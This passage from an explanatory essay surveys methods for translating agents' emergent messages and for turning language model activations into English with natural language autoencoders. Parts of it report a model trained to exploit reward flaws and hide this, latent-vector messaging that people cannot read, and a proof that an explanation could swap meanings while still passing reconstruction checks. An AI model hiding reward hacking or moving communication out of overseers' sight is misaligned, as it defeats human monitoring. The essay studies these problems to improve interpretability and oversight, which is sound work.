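Each of the twelve objects appeared ten times, and the sender used this message for nine of those ten appearances. A model given only the current object would assign the message the same probability for all twelve, so the nearest translation would be a phrase vague enough to cover them all. The receiver can tell which object is meant because it remembers the previous round. Adding the previous object to the speaker state would let belief matching represent the message, provided the phrase list included "same again". The driving agents also carry memory from one step to the next, so they could have developed messages of this kind.

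Some newer systems are designed to send plans. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), pairs of agents headed for two different goals on a grid. Each agent simulated several steps of its own future, and a second network compressed the simulation into a message. As the task became harder, these agents did better than agents that learned a code from reward alone. The planning agents had an advantage, though, because their messages had several symbols, while the other agents' messages had one bit.

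A listener who knows a car's position and goal can often work out its route, so a plan that follows from the current observation loses little in translation. But the plans in this system also depend on earlier observations and on the teammate's last message, and a state made up of only the current observation would omit both. The driving agents in *IntNet* (2026) share current observations in one step and predicted intentions in another. Belief matching in its 2017 form is much better suited to translating the observations than the intentions.

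### Someone has to supply the states

The talk concludes that meanings can be represented compactly without logical formulas "if we have access to world states". To meet this condition, the translator needs the probability of each state before any message is sent, and it needs agents' and people's states described in the same terms.

The probabilities can change which phrase is chosen. Suppose an agent sends a vector only when it is crossing the junction. People say "at the junction" equally often when approaching and crossing, and "going through" equally often when crossing and past it. If cars spend half their time approaching and a quarter in each of the other places, "at the junction" scores 1.10 and "going through" scores 0.69, so "going through" is chosen because its score is lower. If cars instead spend half their time past the junction and a quarter approaching, the scores swap and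 the translation changes. The rules of the driving game fix where cars start and where they have to go, but how long they spend in each place depends on who is driving, so cautious people and fast agents would produce different probabilities on the same roads.

Describing agents' and people's states in the same way also loses information. In the bird game, the same 256 numbers represent what the agent received and what the person saw. If a person mentions a detail that these numbers do not capture, the human model can only treat the choice of words as random. In the driving game, when a driver says "hurry up" out of impatience, the model can connect the phrase only with the driver's position, heading, goal and map.

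A small game has one obvious list of variables, and a program can generate as many new states from it as needed. To translate messages between two warehouse robots with cameras, researchers would need a model of what one robot might be seeing, given what the other sees. They would also need recordings of people talking in the same warehouse, described by the same camera features. Their choice of features would determine in advance which meanings a translation could give the robots' messages. If the features left out the weight of a load, for example, a warning about a heavy box would be translated as a statement about where the robot was standing.

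### Choosing phrases and building them

*Translating Neuralese* describes its candidates as an "unstructured inventory" and leaves the construction of new phrases to future work. This is a problem when the right translation combines two entries on the list. Suppose half of all birds are large and half of the birds of each size have black wings. If a vector conveys both facts, "large bird" and "black wings" each score 0.69, and the search can return only one of them.

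A modest extension would score pairs of phrases. If we treat the phrases as independent evidence, the probability of hearing both in a given state is the product of their separate probabilities. The belief produced by "large bird" and "black wings" together then covers only large birds with black wings, and the pair scores zero. The bird game's 50 phrases form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, few enough to try them all. Scoring combinations would also help to show whether the best phrases for a single vector, such as "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", are all true of what the agent reported or are three imperfect alternatives.

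The independence assumption can fail. People who say "small brown" of a bird may be especially likely to say "light brown" as well, so the second phrase adds little information. Multiplying the two phrases' probabilities would count the brownness twice and make the belief too sharp.

Building a translation word by word instead risks producing malformed phrases, which a list of ready-made phrases avoids. The translator in *Neural Babel* chose each of three words independently, and only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules. Of those, 71% picked out the right objects, compared with 43% of all outputs, so much of the difficulty was in combining the words.

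### Two ways to do without a phrase list

Two later methods do not use the list of human phrases. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) looks for regular patterns inside the messages. Levy and colleagues generate whole English sentences.

| | Belief matching | ASRD | Unsupervised translation |
|---|---|---|---|
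| Type of message | Vectors or symbols | Symbols in fixed positions | Sequences of symbols |
| What people supply | Phrases, with the states in which speakers used them | Attributes of every image | A large collection of captions |
| Output | A phrase from the list | Rules linking symbols to attributes | A new sentence |
| Output when nothing fits | The least bad phrase | No rule | A fluent sentence |

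ASRD first groups messages by one attribute of the image. For instance, it collects all messages about images whose first shape is a circle and finds the positions that hold the same symbol in every one. After doing this for each shape, it discards positions where the symbol is the same in every message, since they can't distinguish anything, and keeps the remaining patterns as rules.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested it on drawings of two shapes in one of four spatial arrangements, with ten speakers and ten listeners. They found 6, 8 or 10 rules per speaker, depending on how the agents' networks processed the images. In the version with six rules, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. One pattern in the other three positions showed that both shapes were filled in and that they differed, but not which was the square and which was the circle. No rule linked any symbol to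 the spatial arrangement.

Belief matching could easily hide this finding, because it would have returned some phrase for every message. The finding is also plausible, since these agents' networks averaged the image features over the whole picture, which loses detail about where things are. The listeners chose the right image only 24% of the time, compared with 36% when the networks kept the layout. Still, the lack of a rule doesn't prove that the information is missing. If a symbol appeared in 80% of messages about one arrangement and 20% of messages about the others, it would be good evidence of the arrangement. Belief matching would handle this tendency easily, but ASRD would find no constant position and report nothing.

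ASRD also replaces one closed list with another, because researchers must define the attributes by hand. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, it found 12 to 25 rules per speaker. For one speaker, each rule combined all eight positions that varied to express a single value, such as skateboarding, so the rules amounted to a dictionary of whole messages with no smaller parts to interpret. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may struggle with codes like this. It would also need changes to work on vectors of continuous numbers, where no position holds exactly the same value twice.

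Levy and colleagues translate the agents' messages without using attributes or a record of what the agents saw. They took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages. They then trained the system to translate English captions into the agents' code and back, rewarding it for recovering the original caption. They did the same starting from the agents' messages.

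Their best score for overlap with human captions was 9.2 out of 100. The same system scored 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions into English, though from a smaller collection. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, but that comparison is weaker than it looks. None of the word sequences in those translations occurred in the training captions, so the score may be near zero mostly because the output did not resemble captions. A better control would compare the fluent translations with captions of the wrong pictures.

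A second measure used a separate network to score how well each sentence matched its picture. The translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for human captions. The method's score is therefore a little under a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human one.

The sentences are new and grammatical, which no phrase list could offer, but their fluency can hide mistakes. For a picture of a table with a laptop and a second monitor, the system produced "A table with a laptop and a mouse". Levy and colleagues attribute such additions to the narrow range of caption lengths in training. The Chinese test has a clearer example, in which the system translated a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as a herd of elephants crossing a green field. Anyone who reads Chinese can catch that mistake, but a reader couldn't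 check a translated agent's message against the original, and the method, unlike belief matching, provides no score that exposes a poor match.

Unsupervised translation uses no states, so it could in principle handle plans and promises, as long as they occur in the English text. Human drivers do say "I will wait for you", so a collection of their conversations would contain the right sentence. The obstacle is the amount of text. Levy and colleagues had almost 592,000 captions, while the driving game produced about 2,000 human messages.

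For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the receiving agent still understands it. This would expose a translation that omitted the laptop if the receiver needed the laptop to identify the picture. A translation that added a mouse that wasn't there might go unnoticed unless one of the other pictures contained a mouse.

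## From agents' messages to the internal states of language models

Andreas and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by suggesting a much wider use for belief matching. Many neural networks consist of an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a decoder, which produces an output from that vector. If we treat the encoder and decoder as players in a communication game, we can calculate what the vector would lead a listener to believe about the input and translate that belief into words. The translation would show which features of the input the encoder passes on.

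They did not test this suggestion, but the problem behind it has become more pressing because some language models now send each other internal vectors instead of text. Researchers have trained other models to describe such vectors in English.

### Language models that send their hidden states

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, its last layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, from which the model chooses the token. When two models work together, the first normally sends its tokens to the second. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a system in which the first model sends its hidden states instead.

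In Interlat's main test, a sender writes a plan for a household task in a simulated home, and the method saves the hidden state from just before each token of the plan. A small trained network, the adapter, converts the saved states into a form the receiver can use. The receiver then gets the task description, followed by the converted states between two markers, and acts. Without the adapter, it completed only 4% of tasks.

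The receiver was trained to produce the correct actions and to make different predictions depending on whether the message came from the right task or another one. It was also trained to keep its predictions from the vectors close to those made from the written plan, which resembles behaviour matching.

With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the receiver completed 70.5% of tasks in familiar settings when given the vectors. It completed 64.3% with the written plan instead, 62.1% with no message and 61.4% with vectors from another task. The receiver evidently used the content of the message, as in the swap test on diffusion models. The advantage was smaller in unfamiliar settings, where the receiver completed 65.4% of tasks with the vectors and 62.2% with no message.

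To interpret the messages, Du and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, swapped and distorted them, and examined the probabilities of the next tokens. The plots showed clusters for different tasks but, like Sukhbaatar and colleagues' plots of their cars' messages, didn't show what any message means. Du and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the messages directly, and that this makes debugging and monitoring harder.

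The receiver did better with the vectors than with the written plan the sender produces together with them, so as a translation of the vectors, the plan may leave out something useful. Du and colleagues also trained a sender to feed its hidden states back into itself and produce as few as eight vectors without writing a plan, so these shorter messages come with no text that could serve as a translation. Producing a message this way took 0.2 seconds instead of 9.2. The receiver then completed 66.4% of familiar tasks, although in unfamiliar settings it did no better than without a message.

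Belief matching in its 2017 form would not help much here. The receiver already has the task description, so it knows what the sender observed, and a message can't change its beliefs about that. The sender adds a plan. As with the driver's promise to wait, a translator could capture the plan only if the speaker state included it.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An activation is the vector that a language model computes at one layer for one token. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described a way to turn activations into English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They work mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method resembles the 2017 suggestion, but they don't present it as derived from belief matching. They note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar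 design, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h and writes a text z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor (AR) receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

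L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what the guess would give.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarises what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This warm start typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
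2. The verbalizer writes new texts and earns more reward the better the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from them. The reconstructor learns from the same texts, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

Unlike the driving agents' vectors, the message here consists of words, and the verbalizer learns from reward alone. The warm start matters because the loss does not require readable English. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as the variance explained rose. The warm start serves much the same purpose as the picture-naming lessons that Lazaridou and colleagues gave their speaker.

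The texts have already helped in audits of new models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's texts referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the texts named that language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

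This is good evidence that the texts can give auditors useful leads, because the training data independently confirmed the hypothesis. But one success doesn't show how often such leads are wrong, and the texts do contain invented details. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the text for a couplet about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another text, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims fit the topic, but false claims didn't become noticeably rarer during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes, trust claims more if they recur at neighbouring tokens, and check conclusions by other means.

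### Recovering the vector and informing a reader

The reconstruction loss is low when a partner model can recover the vector from the text. The partner learns alongside the writer, so it can adapt to any habit the writer has. A belief-matching score instead tests the text on a reader who uses words as people do, and it is low when that reader reaches the right belief.

Kevin Denamganaï turned this difference into a proof in October 2026, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose we rewrite every text with a fixed rule σ that never maps two texts to the same one, and give the reconstructor a rule σ⁻¹ that undoes the change before it reads. The complete path from activation to reconstruction is then

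AR ∘ σ⁻¹ ∘ σ ∘ AV = AR ∘ AV

The two rules cancel each other out, so every score that depends only on this path stays the same. But a person reading the rewritten text sees different claims.

For example, suppose an activation shows that the user's first language is Russian rather than Spanish. One verbalizer writes "a Russian speaker". Another always swaps the two languages and writes "a Spanish speaker", and its reconstructor has learned to swap them back. Both verbalizers, each with its own reconstructor, allow the activation to be rebuilt equally well. A reader who gives such statements a 95% chance of being true is 0.05 nats from the correct belief after reading the first text and 3.00 nats after reading the second.

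An ideal Bayesian listener who had studied the second verbalizer would decode it perfectly, as its reconstructor does. Belief matching detects the exchange because what the words indicate to a reader is determined by human records, which training the autoencoder can't change.

Skyrms pointed out the same symmetry in the lantern code. In practice, the warm start and the style penalty favour ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so a code hidden in the exact wording is unlikely. These tests might not reveal swapped meanings, though, because the French for "a Spanish speaker" could have the same wrong meaning as the English. The themes in the texts usually match the passages the model was reading, which is better evidence against a wholesale swap.

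The proof shows that a good reconstruction can't guarantee a readable explanation. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner which suggests that the two don't necessarily go together in trained autoencoders either. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible explanations. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. The standard autoencoder's plausibility was also low, having fallen from 21% before the second stage of training.

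A text can also allow a good reconstruction by copying what the model has read, without describing the model's internal state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens that the model had read, and it explained 0.64 of the variance.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a philosophical objection that applies even to true statements. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one of its internal features represents Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model reached its answer. If both allow an equally good reconstruction, the loss does not favour the more informative one.

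Belief matching has the same weakness unless the possible states differ in how the model reached its answer. If they differ only in which American state the activation represents, the two phrases produce the same belief and count as translations of each other, just as Davidson's sentences about snow and grass do when no situation makes one true and the other false.

### Finding the right conversation and finding the true account

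Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the texts, using the published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and just under 100 real conversations for each model. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each version. For instance, an adventure about "reality-shifting" became one about "time-traveling".

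The readers were programs, including a language model acting as a judge. In one task, they had to tell the account of the right conversation from accounts of other conversations. In the other, they had to tell the true account from altered copies of it. Some altered copies are easy to reject without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation. The gain is how much the right evidence raises the score above this control score, as a share of the largest possible increase.

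For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above 61.5% of its rivals when it read the right text and above 56.3% when it read the wrong one. The gain is (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 12%.

| Evidence | Finding the right conversation, Qwen | Finding the true account, Qwen | Finding the true account, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's text, read by the judge | within 58–74% | 12% | about 25% |
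| Transcript, read by the judge | about 95% | 92–100% | about 100% |

The range in the first row covers nearly all the readers that used the text or the activation. They could usually tell which conversation a text belonged to, but could barely tell whether a specific claim about it was true.

The 2017 tests were closer to the easier task, since Andreas and colleagues don't mention choosing alternatives that differed in only one detail. A score of 0.75 on birds therefore doesn't show that a translation would distinguish two similar birds.

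Private codes don't explain the poor results. Denamganaï replaced Qwen's reconstructor with Gemma's, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, and used it to compare the texts with the accounts. Gemma's reconstructor separated true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own. In the reverse test, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, but only when the true accounts kept their original wording. So although the loss doesn't rule out relabelling, these autoencoders mostly failed for a different reason.

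The details may not have been in the activation. Each text described a single activation near the end of a conversation, and a linear probe, a simple statistical model, could recover little of the missing detail from it. The test is also stricter than an audit, in which researchers read texts for many tokens and look for themes.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï asked each question again without the hint to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. On one set of questions, a linear probe on the activation could distinguish the two cases, scoring 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where guessing scores 0.5. Yet none of the 1,095 texts for the two models mentioned a hint, and no reader of the texts gained more than 8%.

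The loss is a plausible explanation, because it weights a detail by how far that detail moves the vector. In an invented example, a yes-or-no detail accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, and the reader and the reconstructor both start by treating the two answers as equally likely. The reader again treats the text as right 95% of the time, and the reconstructor treats it as always right.

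| What the text says about the detail | Variance lost | Reader's distance from the right belief, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| The wrong answer | 0.04 | 3.00 |

The wrong answer loses four times as much variance as giving no answer, because it puts the reconstruction twice as far from the truth and the loss grows with the square of the distance. Even that loss is small, and it would be smaller with a reconstructor that has learned to give such claims less weight. Yet the detail could be the most important fact about the model for an auditor.

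### The case for autoencoders, and the improvements of November 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend the texts as a source of hypotheses. For the Russian answers, nobody would have known to ask whether the model had misjudged the user's first language. A model trained to answer questions about activations might also guess the answer from the question, while the verbalizer gets no such cue.

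They tested this use on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The success rate is low, but an auditor can check leads and discard the bad ones.

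Editing the texts can also change what the model does next. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but argue that the edits don't settle whether the state is a plan, a belief or something else that would respond in the same way. They add that independent checks are least available when auditors most need them, for example when a model may be hiding its aims.

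Bazzani and Mossing provide some of the best evidence for the defence. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book, or the native language of an essay's author. They phrased the questions in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's texts than the original document. The texts evidently drew out clues that the model had picked up but did not use when asked directly. The advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone.

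Their study, from November 2026, also improved the method in several ways:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, because some information is clearer in earlier layers.
- It also receives a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens.
- In a short final stage of training, a language model checks the claims in each text against the passage and its likely continuations. It rewards specific, correct claims and penalises false ones.
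- A separate version can read the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, which makes long transcripts cheaper to cover.

The first three changes together improved most test results, and the final stage made the claims about the passage substantially more accurate. That stage also addresses the relabelling problem, at least for claims the judge can check. For example, a verbalizer that wrote "Spanish" for every Russian speaker would lose reward even though it would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

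Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well, because the texts became vague and hedged. Bazzani and Mossing tried to prevent this by giving almost no credit for empty statements, but they also had to limit the accuracy reward to a short stage. Belief matching has the same trade-off, because it scores a vague phrase higher than one that excludes the truth.

Better reconstruction didn't always make the texts more useful. All the test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the texts became worse at revealing a book's period or how the model had solved a mathematical problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Neither longer training nor the new design improved the scores for detecting the influence of a misleading hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the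 hint. The linear probe results in Denamganaï's experiment suggest that activations contain at least some of this information, although that experiment used different models and hints.

### What a belief-matching test would need

The original scoring rule can't be applied unchanged to the autoencoder's texts. It requires the probability that people would write a given text in a given state, which is hard to estimate because nobody else will write the same three paragraphs. A test could instead measure readers' beliefs directly by showing them the text and asking them to bet on the possible states, as Frank and colleagues did with unfamiliar words.

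The researchers would first have to choose a set of states, which means asking something narrow enough to have a list of possible answers, unlike "everything the model is thinking". Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep a different secret word. If the 20 words are equally likely, learning the right one provides ln 20, or 3.00 nats, of information. A reader who spreads a $100 bet evenly across the words has learned nothing. A reader who places $60 on the right word is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, from the truth, so the text has supplied 83% of the information. How the reader divides the rest of the money also matters, because it shows whether they are unsure or confidently wrong.

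The test also needs cases where the correct answer is known. Researchers plant the secret words themselves, and they can find out whether a hint mattered by running the model again without it. Plans and intentions are harder to establish. Denamganaï suggests altering the model's activations in a known direction while leaving the transcript unchanged. Someone who reads only the transcript then cannot tell the altered state from the original, so any success in telling them apart must come from the activations. The researchers would still have to confirm that the alteration produced the intended state, for instance by checking how the model continues the conversation.

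Comparing a reader's bets with the truth doesn't show where information was lost. Comparing them with the predictions of a probe trained on the activations could help. Suppose the probe gives a 90% probability that a hint caused the answer, and a person who has read the text gives 55%. The divergence between the two is 0.29 nats, compared with 0.37 for someone who has no evidence and says 50%. The text has conveyed only about a fifth of the information that the probe found. A probe can miss information too, so its prediction is only the best available estimate of what the activation contains.

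Finally, the readers should be people. Denamganaï used language models and other programs because human readers would have been impractical on that scale, and Bazzani and Mossing also used language models as judges. Such a judge may share the verbalizer's habits, much as the model human of 2017 had learned its words from the same data as the translator. Human readers should also vary in experience, because a researcher who knows that autoencoders invent quotations will discount them, while a newcomer may believe them. Testing both groups, with texts from unrelated activations as a control, would show how much of the benefit depends on knowing which claims to ignore.
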